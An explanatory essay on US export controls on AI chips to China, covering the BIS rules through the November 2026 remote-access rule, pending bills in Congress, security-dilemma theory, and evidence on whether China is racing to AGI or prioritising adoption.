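# China threat models in US AI policy and the case for restricting AI chips

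## AI chips and the US controls on selling them to China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of its most advanced artificial-intelligence chips to China through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules for chips. The Biden administration introduced the controls and tightened them twice. The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened them, and as of December 2026 Congress is close to writing some of them into law.

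Much of the argument over these controls is about China. A ban on selling it AI chips costs American companies sales and invites retaliation, so supporters of a ban have to believe three things. Doubting any one of them is reason enough to favour selling. The first is that China would do something harmful with the chips, or gain a position that is dangerous in itself. The second is that China cannot make enough chips at home or get them some other way. The third is that refusing to sell would not push China into doing something worse than it would have done with the chips.

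### What the chips do

An AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, and most of the computation in building or using one is multiplying and adding those numbers. An ordinary processor runs a few long chains of instructions very fast. An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does thousands of simple multiplications at once, which suits the task far better. "Compute" is the usual word for the processing power these chips supply.

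In the main stage of training, a model guesses the next fragment of a text, called a token, and the training program then nudges every parameter so that the next guess will be a little better. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at about six operations per parameter per token. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, round figures that serve only for the arithmetic:

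6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do at most about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. A single H100 would need roughly 9,500 years, so a developer needs about 38,000 of them to finish in three months.

Running a finished model takes less computation per token than training it, about two operations per parameter, but the total grows with use. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people, or runs thousands of copies of a model for hours on long tasks, may need as many chips to run models as to train them.

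Developers feel the shortage most with frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. Many people in the debate are also thinking of later systems, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all of it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A country that downloads such a model avoids the cost of training it but still needs chips to run it.

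A good AI chip needs fast memory and fast links to other chips as well as a fast processor. A model's parameters are stored in memory and have to reach the processor quickly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside it. Fast links then join thousands of chips into effectively one machine. US regulators have targeted processing speed, links and memory at different times.

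### Who makes them

Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia's American rivals. It depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the high-bandwidth memory.

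A chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre without entering the United States. The United States still claims authority over it under the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to items made abroad using certain American technology or equipment. Every advanced chip factory outside China uses technology or equipment covered by the rule.

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. It designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces them. ASML has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China because the Dutch government has withheld the licence. SMIC therefore has to use an older generation of equipment, which raises its costs and produces more defective chips.

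### The controls from 2022 to mid-2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS first required a licence to sell China AI chips above a set performance level, or the equipment to make such chips. The agency has since said the controls aim to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those BIS considers "critical for military advantage".

The first version of the rule covered a chip only if both its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips exceeded set limits, so Nvidia slowed the links and lawfully sold the modified chips to China. On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the test for links and set limits on processing performance alone. It kept the previous year's China-wide licence requirements (National Law Review, 2023), and the new chip rule applied from 16 November. On 2 December 2024, BIS added eight entries to its control list and revised eight more, covering high-bandwidth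 memory, chipmaking equipment and related software, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS also claimed authority over more foreign-made goods.

US policy then changed direction more than once. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration also halted and then allowed sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for that market. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell China the much stronger H200.

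That last step changed how officials judge licence applications, from a presumption of refusal to a review of each case, but every chip on the control list stayed there. The law requires a licence to sell these chips to China. People on both sides call this a "ban", but whether it blocks sales depends on how officials judge applications, which can change from one year to the next.

BIS also confirmed, on 31 May 2026, that sales to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China require a licence, wherever that company operates. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), administration officials disputed whether the rules had ever excluded such subsidiaries.

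### The remote-access rule of November 2026

These controls governed where chips went, so a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a data centre in another country, an arrangement known as remote access. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology firms.

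This kind of renting was legal in itself. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position. BIS still does not require a license for the rental itself, but it requires one for shipping the chips and asks who will end up using them.

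Reports date the rule to both 16 and 19 November. BIS dated its press release 15 November and filed the text for public inspection on the 16th. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the rule on the 19th, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives that as the day it took effect. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

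BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls ordinary AI chips "SI semiconductors" because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The term does not refer to superintelligence in the usual sense.

Under the central provision, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre, "wherever located", that will provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), more than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Officials will review applications case by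 case.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as a single system. A chip's score in these units is roughly the trillions of operations it does per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's later B200s. The training run worked out above would take 760 H100s more than twelve years. The requirement therefore reaches well beyond frontier training, to customers who want to train a modest model or run a good one. BIS names both training and running models among the uses it means to prevent.

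Several details decide how the provision will work in practice:

- The duty follows the chip. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought its chips, its owner or operator must then get a licence.
- Sellers, data centres and chip factories have to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or a social-media user sees next, are exempt. BIS reasons that they pose a smaller threat.
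- A data centre that was already supplying such volumes before publication has 90 days from 19 November, which means until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. One that carries on without it may "face future export restrictions".

A separate provision now requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent is American and the exporter files reports. BIS judges the risk of chips leaking from these five countries to be unusually high. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS has warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties. The limits on remote access apply worldwide, although some coverage confused the two provisions and described those limits as applying only in the five countries.

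The rule also covers Chinese-designed chips. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways to do so when the designer comes from a country that faces chip restrictions. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

The controls leave Chinese companies one route to these chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that chips kept in the United States need no export licence, and that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres there and use them from abroad.

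### Bills in Congress and the main parties

BIS issued the November rule without prior public comment, and a later administration could drop it just as easily. The government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after four months. A statute would be harder to undo, which is one reason the bills now before Congress matter even where they overlap with what BIS has done.

Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would write control over remote access into the export law. In the Senate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), proposals would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale (the Chip Security Act), and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on supplying Chinese chipmakers (the MATCH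 Act).

The most direct of the bills is the AI Overwatch Act, which Senator Jim Banks has championed. For at least 18 months, it would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that this and two other chip bills were to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout, and his support makes passage likely (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), though none of the bills is yet law.

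The administration is divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department runs the controls, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused it of stalling. BIS (2026) took the odd step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. President Trump has the final say and is trying to keep a trade truce with China's leader, Xi Jinping. The House Select Committee on the CCP, chaired by John Moolenaar, has pressed for stricter limits and welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

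Nvidia has the most revenue at stake, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied Trump in person for looser controls. Huang resigned in November under scrutiny over ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia has since reinstated him. American AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need large amounts of compute and compete with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back. Those companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, want more compute than they can easily get. Huawei gains customers whenever Nvidia loses them. The Chinese government objects to the controls, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within a day of the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries on the new list have data-centre industries to protect but little say in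 the rules.

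## What a threat model claims and when intentions matter

A threat model is a set of claims about what a rival can do, what it wants, and what harm would follow. Anyone arguing about chips for China also needs a view on how China would respond to US pressure. The four parts are therefore capability, intent, use and response to pressure. People who disagree about whether China is "a threat" often disagree about only one of these parts.

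In this debate, capability mostly means what Chinese developers could build with and without American chips. Intent is what China's leadership wants, which might be AGI, wealth, a stronger army, safety from American pressure, or some mixture. Use can differ from intent, because a government that never set out to build AGI could still use an ordinary model for censorship or targeting. Response to pressure is what China would do if American chip sales stopped. It might make do with less, smuggle chips, invest heavily in Huawei, or start a crash programme it had not planned.

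Suppose two analysts agree that China is not racing to AGI today. One favours a ban on chip sales because the Chinese army would find uses even for second-rate models. The other opposes a ban because it might start a race. More evidence about what Chinese leaders currently want would not settle their argument, since they already agree on that. Another pair might agree that Beijing badly wants AGI and still disagree about whether Huawei could supply the chips despite a ban.

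### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that, because no authority stands above states to protect them, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were right about the threat but often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British fleet.

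In Jervis's account, the fear of cooperating while the other side cheats is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see, but one that could not has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead. Advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

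People disagree about AI in much the same way. Some expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, so they consider waiting reckless. Others expect AI to spread gradually through economies and armies, leaving time to react. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the mere possibility of such dominance could set off an intense security dilemma between the United States and China.

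### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts get worse. In the deterrence model, an aggressor tests its opponents, often over something small. If they give way, it concludes that they are weak and demands more. In the spiral model, both sides want only to be safe, but each thinks its own weapons are obviously defensive and sees the other's as a sign of hostility, so every threat brings a counter-threat. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a state brings on a war with a policy that it wrongly expects to make the other side comply, which is appeasement in the deterrence model and punishment in the spiral model.

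Jervis's 1978 article uses a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty to show how the spiral affects intelligent people. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt. Jervis thought that because the officials did not see that their arms might frighten the other side, they could not see fear as a reason for the other side to arm.

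The chip controls could easily lead to the same mistake. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, recounts how American officials presented the October 2022 rules as a limited measure against China's military. A semiconductor expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like "an act of war". Chinese leaders could see them that way even if they were not planning aggression, and an American who is sure the controls are purely defensive will be tempted to take Beijing's protests as evidence of aggressive intent.

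Jervis did not think the spiral model was always the right one. British governments in the 1930s had the lesson of 1914 in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and followed a policy that would have suited a Germany content with its borders. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) notes that states have gone to war both after overestimating an opponent's hostility and after underestimating it. Hindsight does not always show which error they made. Before the First World War, two British Foreign Office officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, disagreed about what Germany wanted, and Crowe took the darker view. Some eighty years later, Jervis wrote that historians still could not be sure whether the answer that guided British policy was correct.

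Someone who applies the deterrence model to chips sees the decision to allow H200 sales as a concession that encourages China to demand more. Someone who applies the spiral model worries more about the remote-access rule of November 2026. The models imply opposite policies, and the choice between them depends on what kind of state China is.

### Telling civilian use from military use

The British navy was alarming partly because any navy that could protect merchant ships could also be used for other purposes. In the abstract of his 1978 article, Jervis lists the difference between defensive and offensive postures among the things that vary from case to case, and writes that the dilemma eases when the two look different. Kot's thesis applies this idea to technology with civilian and military uses. It uses the term distinguishability for how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses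 from its military ones. When distinguishability is low, a state with peaceful plans has trouble proving it, because a state with military plans could give the same assurances.

AI does badly on this test because the same chips can train a shopping assistant and a system that picks targets. But Kot argues that the technology is only one factor, noting that Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips troubles Washington far less than China's progress does. How far a state can direct private companies also matters, as does how closely its civilian and military industries are intertwined.

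Kot then traces the history of American export policy. From the Korean War until 1971, the United States embargoed trade with China on the assumption that any gain to China would end up helping its army. In the 1980s it wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and sold it some military equipment, so the civilian–military distinction hardly mattered. The distinction became important after the Chinese army attacked protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the United States stopped selling arms but wanted to keep selling technology. Under a 1996 rule, for example, civilian buyers in China could import computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. In 2007 the Commerce Department restated the general policy of approving civilian sales and refusing those that would directly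 and significantly help the Chinese military.

Under Xi Jinping, the party tightened its hold on private firms and promoted "military-civil fusion", a policy of bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. American officials first responded by adding individual companies to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that Americans may not freely supply. By Kot's count, the number of Chinese entries listed for military end use rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. In October 2022 the government also imposed controls on China as a whole, which Kot reads as an admission that officials could no longer tell safe buyers from dangerous ones.

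The history fits the theory, but it is a single case, and Kot measures how threatened Washington felt by how strict its export controls were. That makes it hard to separate the perception from the policy it is supposed to explain. Other forces also shaped policy: rivalry with the Soviet Union drove the 1980s opening to China, and in the 1990s American companies argued that European competitors would make any sale they were refused. Kot does not claim that distinguishability explains everything. Events since the thesis also count against a simple version of the theory, because Washington opened the way to H200 sales without any sign that Chinese companies had become easier to tell apart from the Chinese state. Distinguishability may explain why the controls cover a country instead of a list of firms better than it explains how strict they are in a given year.

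Chinese officials have no easier way to separate civilian from military work at OpenAI or Google than American officials have at Chinese companies. Kot cites scholarship that finds public and private institutions more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in China's.

### When intentions decide the question

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts of a threat model fit together. Suppose China is either a determined racer, which pursues AGI as fast as it can whatever the United States does, or a conditional racer, which races only if pressed. Washington does not know which type it faces and assigns a probability of *p* to the determined racer.

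Restricting chips gains *g* against a determined racer, by slowing it down. Against a conditional racer it loses *l*, by provoking a race that would not otherwise have happened. If selling the chips counts as zero, the expected value of restriction is:

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *l* / (*l* + *g*). With *g* = 4 and *l* = 4, the threshold is 0.5, so restriction is worthwhile only if China is more likely than not to be a determined racer. With *l* = 1, the threshold falls to 0.2.

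Two advisers can agree about China's intentions, both putting *p* at 0.3, and still disagree about policy. One thinks a provoked race would be very harmful (*l* = 4), gets an expected value of −1.6 and opposes restriction. The other expects little harm from provocation (*l* = 1), gets +0.5 and supports it. If both used *l* = 1, they would both support restriction even if they disagreed about China's intentions, with one putting *p* at 0.3 and the other at 0.9.

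If restriction does no harm whichever type China is, *l* is zero and so is the threshold. Restriction is then worthwhile at any probability above zero, so China's intentions don't affect the decision. They also don't affect it if *g* is zero, for instance because smuggled chips and Huawei's chips replace every chip withheld, but in that case restriction is never worthwhile. Lost sales and Chinese retaliation would hurt the US whichever type China is, so they reduce *g* and increase *l*, which raises the threshold.

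The case where *l* is zero helps explain an old maxim of defence planning, that states should prepare for what a rival can do, not what it intends to do. Intentions are hard to read and can change. As Jervis observed, even leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors, and a chip sold to a cautious government will still be running if a bolder one takes over. Capabilities seem easier to assess, though less so for AI than for most weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

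The usual objection to the maxim is that it ignores how the rival responds. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three outcomes: only Britain builds a line, only Russia does, or both do. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone, so the memorandum recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither side would build. Jervis thought that people who overlook the security dilemma routinely make this kind of error. They believe they can "play it safe" by adding arms, because they count money as the only cost.

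The same gap exists with chips. Refusing to sell them reduces what China can do this year, but may increase what it can do in ten years if it sends customers and state money to Huawei. So even a planner who cares only about capabilities has to forecast how hard China will work to replace American chips, which depends on what the Chinese government wants. The maxim is sound when *l* is close to zero, but anyone relying on it has to show that this is the case.

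### What counts as evidence of intent

In a passage from his 1976 book quoted by the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide for a US Air Force strategy school, Jervis advised people debating policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary would bear on the dispute. Behaviour is useful evidence if one type of state would engage in it and the other would not. A costly signal is an action that would be a heavy burden for a state without the matching intention. Cheap talk is a statement that is about equally easy to make whatever the speaker's intention.

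Suppose *p* is 0.3, as in the invented example, and a Chinese leader gives a speech about winning in AI. If a determined racer would give such a speech 90% of the time and a conditional racer 80% of the time, the speech should raise *p* only to about 0.33. Suppose instead that Beijing takes scarce chips from dozens of profitable companies and gives them to a single AGI project. If a determined racer would do that 60% of the time and a conditional racer 10%, *p* should rise to 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, only the chip transfer would reverse the decision.

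Budgets are better evidence of the Chinese government's intentions than slogans, especially if they show spending on frontier training at the expense of something else the government values. A large total for "AI" is much less informative, since it may include factory robots and hospital software. Concentrating chips and researchers is better evidence, because it means giving up revenue and disappointing powerful companies. Commitments that are expensive to reverse, such as power stations and data centres built for one project, are also better evidence.

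Public statements are weak evidence that a country is or isn't racing. A government that was racing would have good reason to deny it if a denial might loosen export controls. A company founder who says AGI is the goal may be trying to attract researchers, investors or a subsidy. American statements are no more reliable. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while his administration has made it possible to sell the H200 to China. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026 before the new limits on remote access, take the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a racer either.

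They also judge China by its conduct, and see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the race for nuclear weapons. That is the right kind of evidence to look for, though outsiders could not easily tell a hidden programme from no programme until it became too large to hide.

Conduct can also mislead because it reflects a state's situation as well as its motives. Jervis distinguished misjudging one from misjudging the other, and observed that officials who are unpleasantly surprised usually decide they misjudged the motives. A China short of chips would train fewer frontier models whether or not it wanted AGI, and American controls are one cause of the shortage. A modest Chinese effort since 2022 is therefore poor evidence of what China would do if it could buy as many chips as it wanted. A big push to make chips at home is just as ambiguous, since China might want them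 to race for AGI or only because it had learned not to rely on American suppliers.

An offer to let foreign inspectors into large data centres would be more informative, because a state determined to race would have the most to lose from it. Jervis thought inspection could relieve immediate fears and warn of later danger, making states more willing to risk cooperation. But even perfect inspection could not guarantee that a state's intentions would not change.

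## Whether China is racing to AGI or putting adoption first

Americans who argue about chip policy usually assume one of two models of what China wants from AI. In the racing model, the Chinese state is committed to reaching AGI before the United States because its leaders expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage. In the adoption-first model, China's leaders treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and care less about who builds the most powerful system than about how many factories, hospitals and government offices use AI.

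A racing state would pool its best chips and researchers, guard its best models and accept losses in the rest of the economy. An adoption-first state would spread its money over many industries and let its companies compete. The racing state is the determined racer of the earlier example. An adoption-first China might still be the conditional racer, because a government now focused on factories could decide to race if it became alarmed.

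Neither model fits everyone in China, because the party leadership, the AI companies and their investors want different things. A founder's ambitions are poor evidence of what the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, has decided.

### The leadership's plans

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out a plan to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan mentions AGI only once, in passing, in a line about mathematical models and theories, as the China analyst Kyle Chan noted in a newsletter reproduced on the site Personal Learnings. People who believe China is racing to AGI often start with this plan. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 and the fullest statement of the racing model, treats the plan's one mention of AGI as proof that general intelligence was a core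 research target from the start.

In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thought China was racing to AGI and a Skeptic who did not. The Skeptic pointed out that the government's AI "megaproject" spent only about $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects. During the project, Beijing cared more about facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation.

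In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo stressed the importance of developing 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), its first use of the term. Chinese writers use the term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. ChinaTalk's Believer argued that human-level AI was all anyone was talking about that spring, so the leaders must at least have discussed it. The Skeptic pointed to a *People's Daily* article published a couple of months later, since Party newspapers usually explain big announcements. It contrasted the term with specialised AI and described general-purpose AI as still in its early stages. The Skeptic also noted that the industry ministry then listed "AGI" for funding next to the metaverse and humanoid robots, and asked for data centres with just 1,024 GPUs. Even if those were all H100s, the training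 run worked out earlier would take more than nine years.

ChinaTalk's Skeptic has the stronger argument in that exchange, because the ministry's budget matched the modest reading. City and provincial governments were keener on AGI. Beijing's city government had backed an institute for general AI since 2020, and its 2023 measures called for "exploring new paths" towards AGI. Anhui and Shanghai followed with their own programmes. The Skeptic noted that the details of such local plans were mostly about health care, government services and traffic.

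In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. It seems to have surprised China's leaders as much as anyone. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they responded by inviting AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraging local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure. In April Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, which the Jamestown Foundation calls a tacit endorsement of AGI, but Chan notes that Xi did not mention AGI at that session. The government mostly responded to R1 by telling officials to adopt AI, though it could have started a crash programme to build AGI.

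It did so through the AI+ Initiative (also "AI Plus"), a national programme already under way in 2024 to put AI into manufacturing, science, education, health care and government. The State Council's main document on it, from August 2025, sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and does not directly mention AGI. The Jamestown Foundation still interprets the document as an AGI policy because it makes AI agents and large general models the basis of an "intelligent economy". By that reasoning, almost any policy that favours large models would count as an AGI policy, including many American and European ones.

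The Jamestown Foundation argues more convincingly that Beijing does not see a choice between adoption and AGI. In its account, deployment brings in revenue and public support, frontier research keeps China from depending on foreigners, and the party wants both. If so, a long list of hospital chatbots would be evidence against an AGI programme only if deployment and frontier research competed for something scarce. In China, both need chips, which are in short supply.

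The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, is the best official evidence that China is racing to AGI. It includes a promise to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", using the same Chinese term as in 2023. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models". The drafters evidently mean two different things, so the old translation of the Chinese term no longer works.

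"Explore" is a mild verb, though, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. The same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors, so officials could have used stronger language about AGI if they had wanted to signal urgency. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for believing that AGI is both possible and close. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke had similarly reported in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably would not be enough to reach it.

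### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), spoke of planning for AGI with an "aim to lead the world". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that AGI was the company's ultimate goal. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

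Others disagree. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems and leave the philosophical questions to the Americans.

Even China's AGI enthusiasts may not expect the same things from AGI as an American founder would. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese developers define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. OpenAI is trying to build roughly the same thing, but few of the Chinese developers describe AGI as a finish line that decides everything.

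Many Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by a different route. The leading American companies hope to automate AI research, so that each model helps to build a better one. Qian describes a Chinese school of thought which holds that AGI needs a body, so that a model can perceive the world, act in it through a robot, and learn from what happens. That loop would take much longer to complete. Chinese companies disagree about this approach, and DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots.

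Corporate statements are weak evidence in either direction. The chief executive of Z.ai gave an interview about the path to AGI shortly before the company went public. Conversely, MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, built a system that feeds records of its own work back into training, and justified it in the language of the AI+ Initiative. Qian warns that people who count mentions of "AGI" will miss this kind of work. State money for adoption can also fund AGI research if applicants describe the research in terms of adoption.

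### Where the money goes

ChinaTalk's Believer relied heavily on two announcements from early 2025. The Bank of China launched a five-year programme of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) to support the AI industry. Alibaba promised more than 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had spent on all capital projects in the previous decade.

The bank's programme mixes equity with loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, so it is not a budget for any single project. It covers chips and data but also robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing. State banks avoid risk, as the Skeptic observed, and would be an odd choice to fund a highly speculative project. Alibaba's investment is more like American companies' spending on data centres, though much of it will serve ordinary cloud customers.

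Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

| Who is spending | Announced sum | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, across the AI industry | about $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
| Alibaba, on cloud and AI infrastructure | about $53 billion over three years | $18 billion |
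| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion in 2026 | $650 billion |

ChinaTalk's 2025 comparison used 2024 spending of $77.8 billion by Amazon, $75.6 billion by Microsoft and $52.6 billion by Google. Their average was about four times Alibaba's planned yearly spending. The 2026 average for the four American companies is about nine times Alibaba's planned figure. Alibaba is only one Chinese company, and its plan dates from last year, but the gap has clearly grown.

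By contrast, none of the major Chinese AI start-ups with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion in early 2025. DeepSeek had no outside investors, and *Forbes* guessed that it was worth between $1 billion and $10 billion. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns.

In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan, or about US$7.4 billion, according to Li (2026), *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. A luggage maker that had invested through a fund then had to disclose its stake. From that filing, AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek was worth 351 billion yuan, or about US$52 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In October the company raised nearly US$16 billion more, and The Information's *Behind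 DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

These investors knew they were funding an attempt to build AGI. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had told them repeatedly in May that this was the goal. Graylin and colleagues say DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and that its value depends on its status as a national champion and the expectation that the state will support it. The Skeptic's claim that nobody in China would bet big on AGI is therefore out of date.

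State funds' interest in DeepSeek does not show that the state has adopted Liang's goal. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes government-backed investment across the technology sector, and a new $138 billion national venture fund has robots and other "embodied AI" as a key target. Graylin and colleagues add that China's regional leaders are assessed on jobs, tax base, innovation and social stability. Officials judged on these measures have good reasons to want a share of DeepSeek even if AGI never arrives.

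### ChinaTalk's verdict and the signs since

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, no single national project, and enormous funding gaps between Chinese and American developers. The Believer's best argument was that DeepSeek had changed the mood. ChinaTalk said it would change its verdict if the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources" while also changing their tone in public.

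The evidence on centralising since then is mixed. DeepSeek's two funding rounds put far more money into one AGI company than China ever had before, and part of it comes from the state. But Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and others still compete with DeepSeek for customers, staff and chips, and nobody has reported an order to hand any of these over. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, Jordan Schneider still saw no coordinated national strategy even for the cheaper project of undercutting American companies with free models, but thought one might be emerging.

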